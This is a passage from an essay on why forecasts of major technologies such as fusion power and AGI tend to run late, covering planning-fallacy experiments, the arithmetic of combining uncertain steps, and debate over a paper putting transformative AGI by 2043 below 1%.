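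Some of the same researchers found compression two years later, in *Effect of Presentation Format on Judgment of Long-Range Time Intervals* (Agostino, Zana and colleagues, 2019). The pooled answers of 18 students gave exponents of 0.75 and 0.77, close to Kim and Zauberman's figure, but no single type of curve best fit more than half of the individuals. Another group saw bare numbers, such as "9" instead of "9 months", and their answers followed a similar curve, so people in these experiments may be judging partly how big a number is and only partly how long a time feels. The curve was different when a third group judged the time until events in their own future, such as a wedding.

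Even if everyone compressed future time, their forecasts wouldn't necessarily be too early. The volunteers started with an interval and reported how long it felt, whereas a forecaster starts with an event and has to estimate its date. Suppose a new drug feels six times as far away to a chemist as a conference three months from now. If her sense of time follows Kim and Zauberman's curve, 36 months feels six times as long as three, so she should say 36 months rather than 18, and the compression cancels out.

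Compression could still make forecasters careless about the far end of a long forecast. If the curve held over decades, the ten years from 40 to 50 years ahead would feel less than half as long as the next ten years from now. A forecaster might then say "40 years" or "50 years" without feeling much difference, but this could make the forecast too late as easily as too early. The curve may not hold that far ahead. *Willing to wait*, a study of anorexia and patience, extended the line-marking task to ten years, which is still shorter than many technology forecasts.

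Forecasters also usually name a year, such as 2050, while these experiments mostly asked about lengths of time. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect*, point out that researchers have rarely compared how people perceive dates and lengths of time. Zauberman and colleagues did so only in a pilot study of 28 people.

### Coming events and past ones

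The future may also feel nearer than the past. Caruso, Van Boven and colleagues (2013), in *The Temporal Doppler Effect*, asked 98 commuters at a Boston railway station to think either one year ahead or one year back and rate how far away that day felt from 1 to 10. Ratings averaged 5.3 for the future and 6.3 for the past. In an online survey of 323 people, Valentine's Day felt closer eight days before it than seven days after it.

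An ambulance's siren sounds higher as it approaches and lower as it drives away, which is called the Doppler effect. Caruso and colleagues think something similar happens with time, because people imagine future events coming towards them and past events moving away. To test this, they gave 80 students virtual reality headsets that simulated moving along a tree-lined road. Students who travelled forwards felt that a date three weeks ahead was closer than one three weeks ago. The difference disappeared for students who travelled backwards.

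The effect is a difference between two feelings, not a mistake about how long a year is. The ratings also can't be converted into lengths of time. In a companion study, students rated a day one month ahead at 5.2 on the same ten-point scale, nearly the same as the commuters' rating of a day one year ahead. The two groups were different people in different places, but if a month and a year can get the same score, we can't tell from the score whether someone would predict fusion power ten years too early.

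### Planning from a story

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) explains that people who commit it confidently believe their own project will go as planned, even though they know that the vast majority of similar projects have run late. Someone who doesn't know how similar projects went can be too optimistic without committing this fallacy.

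Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people making predictions rely too much on the details of the present task, which they called singular information, and too little on the record of similar tasks, which they called distributional information. Suppose a student has to predict when she will finish an essay. She can consider that it has three sections left to write and that she is free on Saturday, or she can remember that her last four essays each took a week longer than she expected.

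Buehler and colleagues tested this on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. They asked each student to predict as accurately as possible when they would hand the thesis in, then to give a best-case date if nothing went wrong and a worst-case date if everything did. The course coordinator recorded the real dates. The students took 55.5 days on average.

| Forecast | Average | Actual average ÷ forecast average | Students who finished by then |
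| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 2.0 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 1.6 | 30% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 1.1 | 49% |

The best estimates alone would be ambiguous evidence, because the students may have been naming their most likely finishing date. The worst-case forecasts are harder to explain that way, because about half the students hadn't finished by a date that was supposed to allow for everything going wrong.

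The averages also understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't handed in their theses two semesters later. Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between their best estimates and the actual times, but about 70% of the students missed the date they gave as their best estimate.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework, and could make out 67 of the recordings. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, such as going to use a parent's computer that day. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about past problems. The students were 84% sure on average that they would finish by the date they gave, but only 44% did. The delays were small, since those who finished took about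 seven days instead of the predicted six.

People often explain their lateness in a way that lets them ignore it next time. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain why they had once finished a task later than expected, and why a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students blamed temporary circumstances more, and lasting habits less, for their own lateness than for their friend's. If a student thinks his last essay was late because his computer broke, he has no reason to expect the next one to be late. But something else may go wrong, and he could allow time for that without knowing what it will be.

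Buehler and colleagues then gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third did the same, but also had to describe how they might finish the exercise as close to its deadline as they had finished their earlier work.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished on time | Average error, early or late |
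| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled earlier work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected it to this exercise | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past made almost no difference until the students had to connect it with the exercise. Then the bias disappeared, but the average error didn't shrink, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. Forecasters who use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, to correct for optimism may likewise remove the bias across a group without making any one forecast more accurate.

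Relying entirely on their memories would also have misled these students, by making their predictions too late. They recalled finishing most assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one considerably earlier.

The planning fallacy isn't universal, either. *Backward planning*, an article on predicting when tasks will be done, lists studies that found it in personal, academic and paid work. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency towards optimism in a wider review of time estimates. A student who predicts when she will finish an essay also has to predict how hard she will work and what else she will do that week. People who estimate only the hours of work in a well-defined job may be less prone to this kind of mistake.

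### Observers expect more delay

People seem to be much less optimistic about other people's work. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new volunteers to predict when students in the "prediction only" group would finish the computer exercise. Each volunteer knew one student's deadline and prediction. Some also saw the student's written plans, some saw when the student usually finished assignments, and some saw both.

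On average, the students predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. Dividing the average actual time by the average forecast gives about 1.2 for the students, who underestimated the distance, and 0.8 for the observers, who overestimated it.

Observers were much more likely than students to mention the student's past work, as Buehler and colleagues had expected. But even observers who saw only the plans predicted 8.0 days on average, so knowing someone's history can't explain most of the difference. More than half of those observers mentioned possible problems, compared with about a tenth of the students. The students were working out how to finish the exercise, whereas the observers were deciding whether to believe them.

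The observers' average error was 2.7 days and the students' was 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Pessimism therefore didn't make the observers more accurate. This exercise happened to go faster than the students' earlier assignments, so the result doesn't show that observers always expect too much delay. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to underestimate the time when a task goes more slowly than usual.

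### Steps left off the list

Someone who is asked how long it will take to cook dinner might say an hour. If she lists the steps first, she may count 20 minutes of shopping, 15 of chopping, 45 of cooking and 10 of looking for a clean pan, and estimate an hour and a half for the same dinner.

In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans had people break a task into its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, before estimating how long it would take. In one scenario, people imagined getting ready for a date with an attractive stranger. According to Moher's thesis on the planning fallacy, unpacking led people to give longer estimates and reduced the fallacy.

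Kruger and Evans drew on support theory, which Tversky developed with Derek Koehler to explain how people judge probabilities. According to the theory, a more detailed description of an event makes it seem more likely. For example, people might think "death from an accident" is more likely when they read a list that includes car crashes, falls and drownings. The list reminds them of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to those they had already considered. Similarly, describing a task in detail reminds people of steps they had forgotten and makes the ones they remembered seem larger.

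Unpacking doesn't always reduce the planning fallacy. It failed to do so in a 2021 experiment in which online workers broke up their to-do lists. Carney (2023), in a conference poster, reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance. For example, the time a bus takes in traffic depends partly on chance. Psychologists call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from not knowing a fact, such as how long it takes to drive a known route on an empty road. Carney had not yet tested whether unpacking also made estimates more accurate.

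That distinction could matter for technology. The opening date of the first commercial fusion plant is uncertain partly because of chance and partly because forecasters don't know what engineers have yet to discover. If Carney is right, listing the steps might do little to lengthen a forecast when the doubt comes mainly from lack of knowledge. A poster is weak support for this conclusion, though.

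Listing tasks can even make a date feel nearer. Caruso and colleagues asked some people to list what they planned to get done in the next three weeks. These people rated the end of that period as closer than people who made no list did (4.3 against 6.1). This seems to contradict Kruger and Evans, but the date in Caruso's experiment was fixed, and a long list of jobs makes people feel short of time when the date can't move. When the date is open, as it was for Kruger and Evans, each job is a reason to move it later. Forecasters also choose the date themselves, so Kruger and Evans's result is more relevant to them.

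### Do people picture distant events too vaguely?

Construal level theory, developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, offers a reason why people might overlook more steps when a goal is further away. According to the theory, people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. A student who will move house next year may think of it as "starting a new life in Leeds", but a week before the move she thinks about boxes, van hire and the electricity meter. Her earlier picture left out nearly all the jobs that take time.

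If this also applies to technologies, people will picture a fusion plant in 2060 as "clean, limitless energy" and forget that workers have to replace the reactor's damaged inner wall. They should also underestimate the distance to remote milestones more than to near ones, because they picture remote ones more abstractly.

One result from Caruso and colleagues complicates this explanation. They asked some people to imagine a day one year away in general terms, and others to imagine where they would be and what they would be doing that day. The day felt further away to the first group (6.7 versus 5.9). So thinking about a milestone abstractly might make it look close by hiding some of the work, but also make it feel far away. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect will be stronger when someone has to name a year. The theory may therefore explain why people leave out steps, but it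 is poor evidence that they underestimate the distance.

### From a thesis to a power plant

None of these experiments tested a forecast of a major technology. One student can write a thesis in a few months, but a fusion plant depends on thousands of people, many of whom don't know one another, over several decades. Illness can delay a student's thesis, but work on fusion may continue at other laboratories when one loses its best engineer. Students can also ignore how long their last essay took, while forecasters of human-level AI have no such record to ignore because nobody has built it before.

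Some evidence comes from larger projects. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study of power stations in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams of technicians would take to overhaul equipment. In 1871 British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a railway reach the west coast within ten years, but it took 14, or 1.4 times as long. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it early in 1963. It opened in 1973, after about 2.7 times as long as planned.

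Buehler and colleagues chose the railway and the opera house because they were famous for running late, so the two are weak evidence about large projects in general. Politicians also sometimes promise early dates to win approval, which is a different problem from misjudging the work. Railway engineers in 1871 already knew how to build a railway, but anyone forecasting the first fusion plant has to allow for the time it takes to find out how to build one.

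Whether a forecaster is more like the student or the observer may also matter. A physicist predicting when her own reactor will run is planning her own work and might easily forget to allow for setbacks. A forecaster with no part in building it has less reason to think through the plan and more reason to ask what could go wrong. Some past forecasts fit this pattern. In the Austrian Delphi survey, people who rated themselves most expert gave the most optimistic answers, although strategic optimism could also explain that. The superforecasters of 2022, who were outsiders to AI, greatly overestimated how long AI would take to win a mathematics gold medal. But most of the people at the 1989 computer chess championship, who were close to the work, also overestimated the distance.

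Of the habits psychologists have studied, leaving out steps is the most likely to affect long-range technology forecasts. It happens whenever a forecaster judges the path only from an incomplete list of steps, and the list for a new technology is nearly always incomplete. Planning from a story in which each step succeeds probably affects these forecasts too, at least when people are forecasting their own projects. Compressed future time and the temporal Doppler effect are much weaker candidates, because we can't tell from either whether a forecast date will move earlier or later.

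This is still an inference from small tasks to very large ones. In the laboratory, people gave longer estimates after they listed steps they already knew about, but the steps that delay a new technology may be ones nobody could have listed. In 1957 Simon could have allowed time for building faster computers and writing better chess programs, but hardly for training a neural network on billions of web pages.

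## How do unseen steps add up to a long delay?

Even without wishful thinking, a forecaster can have sensible views about every part of a project and still predict a completion date that is decades too early. Few people can combine uncertain times in their heads, and several common shortcuts make the total too short.

### Steps in sequence

Suppose that in 2000 an engineer believes a fusion plant needs five more advances, each of which has to wait for the one before. She expects each to take four years, so she forecasts that the plant will open in 5 × 4 = 20 years, in 2020. She is right about all five, but the plant also needs five other advances that she doesn't know about, and those take four years each too. It opens in 2040, so her duration ratio is 2.

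More generally, if a forecaster sees a share s of the work and judges that share correctly,

duration ratio = 1 ÷ s

Overlooking a fifth of the work (s = 0.8) gives a ratio of 1.25, overlooking half gives 2, and overlooking four fifths gives 5. Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast about computer chess had a ratio of 4. If overlooked steps were the whole explanation, they saw only a quarter of the work.

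In experiments, people who list the steps of a task tend to give longer estimates, but they can't list steps they haven't thought of. The engineer could still allow for unforeseen steps by doubling her estimate if her earlier projects usually needed twice as many steps as she had planned. That estimate might be too long, because steps can also become unnecessary. If a better computer model had removed the need for three of the ten advances, the plant would have taken 28 years.

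### The most likely year is usually too early

The length of each step is also uncertain, and the uncertainty is lopsided. A project that people expect to take 20 years can't finish more than 20 years early, but it can finish 40 years late. Statisticians often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Two numbers define it:

- M is the median time.
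- σ (sigma) is the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the time's logarithm. When σ is 0.7, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true time lies between half the median and twice the median.

The table uses a median of 20 years and a spread of 0.7. The letter e stands for the constant 2.718.

| Estimate | Formula | Years | Chance of taking longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely time (mode) | M × e^(−σ²) | about 12 | 76% |
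| Median | M | 20 | 50% |
| Average (mean) | M × e^(σ²/2) | about 26 | 36% |

A forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly and names the most likely year will therefore be too early about 76% of the time. Greater uncertainty makes the most likely year earlier and this error more common. If the spread is 1 instead of 0.7, the median stays at 20 years, but the most likely time falls to about seven years and the chance of taking longer rises to 84%.

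The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a real forecast of this shape in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that matches top experts at nearly any mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than about 25 years. Ord complains that people treat a single forecast year as the point when they can start objecting that nothing has happened.

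Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, is even more lopsided. His median is 2038, 12 years away when he wrote, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. A lognormal distribution with the same median and lower limit would have an upper limit of only 48 years, so the table may understate how far off the most likely year can be.

### Why medians don't add up

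A forecaster could avoid that mistake by estimating the median time for each step, but those medians usually add up to less than the median time for the whole project.

Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, suspects that this is one reason programmers miss their deadlines. His example is a task with equal chances of taking half a week, one week or two weeks. The median is one week, but the average is about 1.17 weeks, because the slowest outcome adds a week to the median while the fastest saves only half a week.

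Now suppose a project consists of two such tasks, A and then B, and that how long one takes has no effect on the other. All nine of these totals, in weeks, are equally likely:

| | B takes ½ | B takes 1 | B takes 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A takes ½ | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A takes 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| A takes 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Adding the two medians gives two weeks, but five of the nine totals are longer than that. The median total is 2.5 weeks.

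Guszejnov (2019), in *Why projects go over time?*, takes three lognormal tasks, each with a median of 1 and a spread of 1. The medians add up to 3, but the project takes longer than 3.98 half the time. This gap widens with more tasks and more uncertainty. A manager who adds up safe estimates instead will allow far too much time. Each task has a 1% chance of taking longer than 10.24, and three times that is about 31, but the whole project has a 1% chance of taking longer than just 18.85, because three tasks rarely all run very late together.

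The engineer's five visible steps are a less extreme case. If each has a median of four years and a spread of 0.7, the median for all five is about 24 years, and she has roughly a 30% chance of finishing within the 20 she forecast. That median is only about 1.2 times her forecast, so adding medians can't by itself explain forecasts that were wrong by a factor of three or four.

A few mistakes can combine to make a forecast much too short. Suppose a forecaster sees only five of the ten steps and assumes each takes its most likely length, about two and a half years. She forecasts 12 years, but the median for all ten steps is about 49 years, four times as long.

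These sums assume that a delay to one step doesn't affect the others. If Bernhardsson's two tasks always went equally well or badly, the only possible totals would be one, two and four weeks, and the median would be exactly two. The steps towards a fusion plant are probably partly linked, because they face different technical problems but often depend on the same government's budget. When steps are linked in this way, the median total is closer to the sum of their medians, but a very long total is also more likely. The average total equals the sum of the averages whether or not the steps are linked, so averages are safer to work with.

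### When every step has to finish, and when one is enough

Some steps can go on at the same time. A fusion plant might need a tougher inner wall, a supply of fuel, better magnets, machines to carry out repairs and a licence. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2045. It is tempting to say that the plant also has a 50% chance by 2045, but if p is the chance for each step and n is the number of steps, the chance that all of them are ready is

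pⁿ = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. For the plant to have a 50% chance, each of the five would need a chance of about 87%.

The effect reverses when engineers are trying several routes and only one has to work. Suppose five companies each have a different design for a reactor, and each design has a 20% chance of working by 2045. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so there will probably be a reactor even though every company will probably fail.

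The same difference appears in years. Take five projects, each with a median of 20 years and a spread of 0.7.

| Arrangement | Median time to the milestone | Duration ratio for a forecast of 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One after another | about 120 years | 6 |
| All at once, and all have to finish | about 44 years | 2.2 |
| All at once, and the first to finish is enough | about 9 years | 0.45 |

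Both probabilities again assume that the projects are independent. If all five parts of the plant depend on one breakthrough with a 50% chance, they may all be ready together, and the plant's chance is close to 50% rather than 3%. If all five companies rely on the same untested alloy, the chance that at least one design works may be little higher than the chance for a single design.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

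*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies this kind of arithmetic to human-level AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they put at $25 an hour. This excludes a brilliant AI that costs $1,000 an hour and a cheap one that does only some jobs well.

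They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met.

| Condition, by 2043 | Chance | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
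| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Few of these numbers look extreme, and their typical value (the geometric mean) is 58%. Sanders said the product was so small precisely because of their uncertainty about each condition. To reach a 50% chance overall, the typical condition would need a chance of about 93%.

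Small changes to the probability of every condition therefore change the overall probability a lot. The paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, which corresponds to a typical probability of 91% per condition. In a later comment, Sanders guessed 3% for 2053, which corresponds to 70% per condition. He pictured the odds as an S-curve, very low for the first twenty years and then rising as people have time to build factories, gather data and recover from setbacks.

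### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers replied that the paper's argument was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In this fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these to get a tiny probability for the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen.

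Yudkowsky's main example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplied together, these put his overall chance at about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

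Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia version of the argument, accepts that a low forecast at the start may have been reasonable, but criticises Silver's 50% for each late stage. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the fifth should be much better than they looked at the beginning. Silver needed the chance of Trump passing the fifth stage given that he had passed the first four, which is hard to imagine before the first stage.

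If there is a 50% chance that a new colleague speaks Japanese, there is also about a 50% chance that she can order soup in Tokyo, about a 50% chance that she can ask for the bill, and so on for five such tasks. The chance that she can do all five is still close to 50%, because if she can order the soup, she can almost certainly do the rest.

Yudkowsky also blames a fear of sounding overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks the market's forecast for Trump into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A careful forecaster may hesitate to say 90% about anything in politics. But if ten stages each have a 95% chance, the outcome has about a 60% chance, and a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage can give it at most 11%.

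The third mistake on his list is to overlook alternative routes and so treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.

Jeff Kaufman questioned the label "multiple stage fallacy" in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, he called the label "very premature" because Yudkowsky had based it on two examples. One of them was Kaufman's own estimate of whether people frozen after death would ever be revived, which nobody can check yet. He pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the rates at successive stages. An online shop might find that 10% of visitors put something in their basket and that half of those pay, so it expects 50 sales from 1,000 visitors. In his experience, such estimates work much better than guessing the total.

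The shop has data that Silver lacked. It has counted how many of the thousands of people who filled a basket went on to pay, so it knows the probability of the second step given the first. We have no such data for AGI, because nobody has observed even one world where the algorithms were invented, so we can't count how often cheap robots follow.

### Do all ten conditions have to be met separately?

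Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the fallacy and argued that they had avoided it. They had kept the conditions general, so that any kind of algorithm would do, and had tried to imagine a world in which the earlier conditions were met and where, for example, people build chip factories much faster than today. Without that assumption, Sanders said, their 46% estimate for chips and power would have been far lower.

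In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic named Paul objected that conditional probabilities don't help if the conditions aren't all necessary. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average, and answering 1 in 32 because each number has to be above its own average. Similarly, the chance that a family's flights, hotel, food, car and museum tickets all cost less than expected is about 3%, but the chance that the whole holiday does is about 50%, because a cheap hotel can make up for an expensive flight.

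AI has similar trade-offs. If algorithms need a tenth of the computing power that people expected, AI can meet the $25 limit on chips that cost ten times as much, and the world needs fewer new chip factories. Better software can also make up for clumsier robots. Sanders replied that the paper's estimate of the running cost does allow for this, because it averages over a wide range of computing needs. He added that if those needs were 10 to 100 times lower than the paper assumed, the chance of meeting the $25 limit would rise by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even a 20-point rise, to 36%, would bring the final probability to only 0.9%.

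Another commenter noticed that the paper counts five kinds of event that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. He suggested three: an international race, an expensive AI that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that brings in huge investment. He gave each a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later. The chance that at least one does so is

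1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

and the overall forecast rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it is still about 3%. His percentages are guesses, and he admitted that if AI is decades off track, even a race may not be enough. But a list that contains only setbacks will always push the answer down, and the reply to him called it "very reasonable" to include the other kind and accepted that doing so gives much higher numbers.

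Sanders also conceded part of a criticism about war. The paper puts the chance that war derails AI at 30%, largely because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. But that estimate assumes chip production has already expanded massively, in which case Taiwan would probably matter less. Even if the risk of war were zero, the total would rise only to about 0.6%.

The most important disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development. Sanders doubted that automating half the work of a laboratory with 400 staff would transform its progress, since the other half, and a shortage of computers for experiments, would still hold it back. He also thought it circular to assume that AGI will help build the chip factories needed to train the first AGI. Paul thought that automating research would make every later condition much easier to meet. If inventing the algorithms has a 60% chance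 and each of the next four conditions then has a 90% chance, multiplying these by the paper's own figures for derailment gives a total probability of about 15%.

### How the conditions looked in late 2026

By 2026, three of the paper's twenty years had passed, and the condition about algorithms looked more likely to be met. In 2023 Sanders thought it clear that nobody had the algorithms for AGI. Since then AI has progressed from research tasks that take an expert seconds to tasks that take hours or days. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best AI already counts as AGI, though he would set the bar higher. In an October 2026 poll, about half of the AI researchers who answered still thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so 60% for this condition may not be far too low even now.

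The evidence on learning and cost is mixed. Language models learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and as one of the paper's critics pointed out in 2023, GPT-4 could already write for far less than $25 an hour. But the paper's conditions cover nearly every job. Sanders argued that AI learns slowly when it has to practise in the real world, as self-driving cars do. He said he would keep his forecast if robotaxis spread across the United States by 2030 but stay rare elsewhere, and raise it a lot if they learn new countries' roads and signs so quickly that they spread around the world.

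AI's progress in mathematics and coding is much weaker evidence about robots. Sanders noted that companies rarely use remote-controlled robots, even though plenty of people would operate one for a dollar an hour. This suggests that robots' hardware is a problem as well as their software, and better software may not fix the hardware problem soon.

None of the five derailments had stopped AI's progress by late 2026, but 17 years remained. In March 2026, Ord still thought it possible that China would invade Taiwan by 2035.

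A reader can update the forecast by treating some conditions as met. Setting the probabilities for algorithms and learning to 100% gives 1.7%, and setting the one for cost to 100% as well gives about 10%. Yudkowsky's check on Silver can be repeated with that last figure. If it were 2033, and AI could learn nearly any job and cost less than $25 an hour to run, a 10% chance that it could do nearly all jobs at that price by 2043 would seem much too low, because every large company would be trying to buy the robots and chips. Factories and power stations take years to build, but the paper's figures still look like estimates based on conditions in 2023 rather than in that imagined 2033.

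Other forecasters give far higher odds. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That milestone seems close to transformative AGI, yet the paper's figure for 2043 is more than a hundred times lower. Part of the difference is that the researchers were asked only what machines would be able to do, while the paper's forecast also requires enough chips and robots to do the work. When asked about whole occupations, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098, which is much closer to the paper's 41% by 2100.

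The forecasters behind *AI 2027* focus on the kind of step Paul thought would speed up the rest, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In 2026, they moved their predicted dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The paper's estimate of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is probably much too low, because its conditions overlap and it leaves out events that could speed AI up. The paper may still be right that robots, chips and power will take longer than people expect when they think only about software. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by 2043, that won't show that the estimate was right, since someone who gave it a 40% chance would also have expected it not to arrive.

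### When multiplying stages helps

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages corrects the underestimate when every stage is necessary and the forecaster has some record of how often each one follows the last. The 1976 plan for a fusion plant by 1990 needed about 15 generous annual budgets in a row. If Congress had a 90% chance of approving such a budget in any one year, the chance of 15 in a row was 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, though a supporter might have felt safe assuming that the funding would continue.

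Even here, the result depends on whether one year's funding affects the next. A Congress that has just paid for fusion may be more likely to pay again, because it would hate to abandon what it has started building. If the chance rises to 97% after the first year, the chance of all 15 payments is about 59%. The plan's supporters would have done better to look up how long Congress had kept funding other big projects than to guess either figure.

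The method makes a milestone look further away than it is if the list includes an unnecessary stage. Forecasters can check for this by asking, for each stage, whether the milestone could still arrive without it. A forecast of when people could read a library's books at home would have failed this test if it had required publishers to agree on one disc format, because the web made discs unnecessary.

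## Can early progress, or evolution's timetable, show how far there is to go?

When forecasters can't list the steps that remain, they sometimes assume that later results will come as quickly as the first ones did. They may also treat the time evolution took to produce an ability in animals as a sign of how hard it will be to engineer. Both methods have led forecasters to predict some milestones too early and others too late.

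### The first-step fallacy

In 1952 machine translation research amounted to about three full-time jobs worldwide. By the end of 1958 it had grown to the equivalent of at least 200 full-time jobs and cost about $3 million a year. Researchers had written programs that turned Russian, German or French into rough English that an expert could often follow, and many of them felt that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this an illusion. The researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

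The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, credited Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the "first-step fallacy". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

An observer can't use the monkey's climbing speed to predict when it will reach the moon, because the tree is only 30 metres tall. If the monkey climbs those 30 metres in the first minute, the observer could measure its speed accurately, make no mistake in the arithmetic, and still wrongly conclude that it will cover the 384,000 kilometres to the moon in about 24 years.

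In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI was like the climber in the tree or like an object approaching the speed of light, for which each further gain is harder than the last. If progress is only getting harder, the milestone is further away than it looked, but if the method can't reach the milestone at all, its past speed can't help anyone predict when the milestone will arrive.

Treating an early failure as proof that the goal is out of reach is just as risky. Bar-Hillel believed he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be achieved. His best-known example was a story about a boy who finds his toy box in a pen. He argued that no program could tell that this "pen" was a playpen, because it would need to know how big boxes and pens usually are. Today's language models translate the story correctly. He was right that translation was much further away than his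 colleagues thought, but it was still achievable.

Dreyfus made a similar mistake when he argued that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked him for this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In 2024 a robot built by Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against human players.

### Did language models refute it?

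In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applied the first-step fallacy to modern AI. She described it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program must bring human-level AI closer. She noted that people had welcomed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as such steps. In her view, a lack of common sense had always kept such programs from leading to general intelligence.

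She also warned that the names of tests encourage the fallacy. By 2021 programs had beaten the measured human score on several tests with names like "reading comprehension". But a program can often find the right answers through statistical shortcuts. For example, it might learn that the answer to "how many" is usually "two", and score well without understanding the passage. A reader who sees only the name and the score will think that machines have learned to read.

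The best reply to Mitchell is the later progress of language models. Engineers train such a model to predict the next word in a text. That word may belong to a French translation, a legal argument or a computer program, so a model that predicts better also tends to get better at translating, arguing and programming. Progress on this one objective, which sounds as narrow as chess, carried over to hundreds of tasks that nobody had programmed separately, whereas Deep Blue's skill at chess was no use for anything else.

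This refutes the strong claim that success on a narrow objective never leads to wider ability. It also weakens Mitchell's point about common sense, since language models now answer many everyday questions that defeated earlier programs. But it doesn't show that the same path leads all the way to human-level AI. Companies also now train their models further on mathematics and programming, so some recent gains come from direct practice and are weaker evidence that narrow training leads to wider ability.

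Critics of language models sometimes make the opposite inference, concluding from a model's failure at a task that it lacks the underlying ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. One group of researchers concluded that "reasoning" models don't think, because the models failed at larger versions of logic puzzles. Another researcher concluded that models have no grasp of other people's beliefs, because the models failed at altered versions of the standard tests. The paper objects that such abilities come in degrees and vary between people. Most people can multiply 12 by 15 in their heads but not two ten-digit numbers, and nobody concludes from this that they can't multiply.

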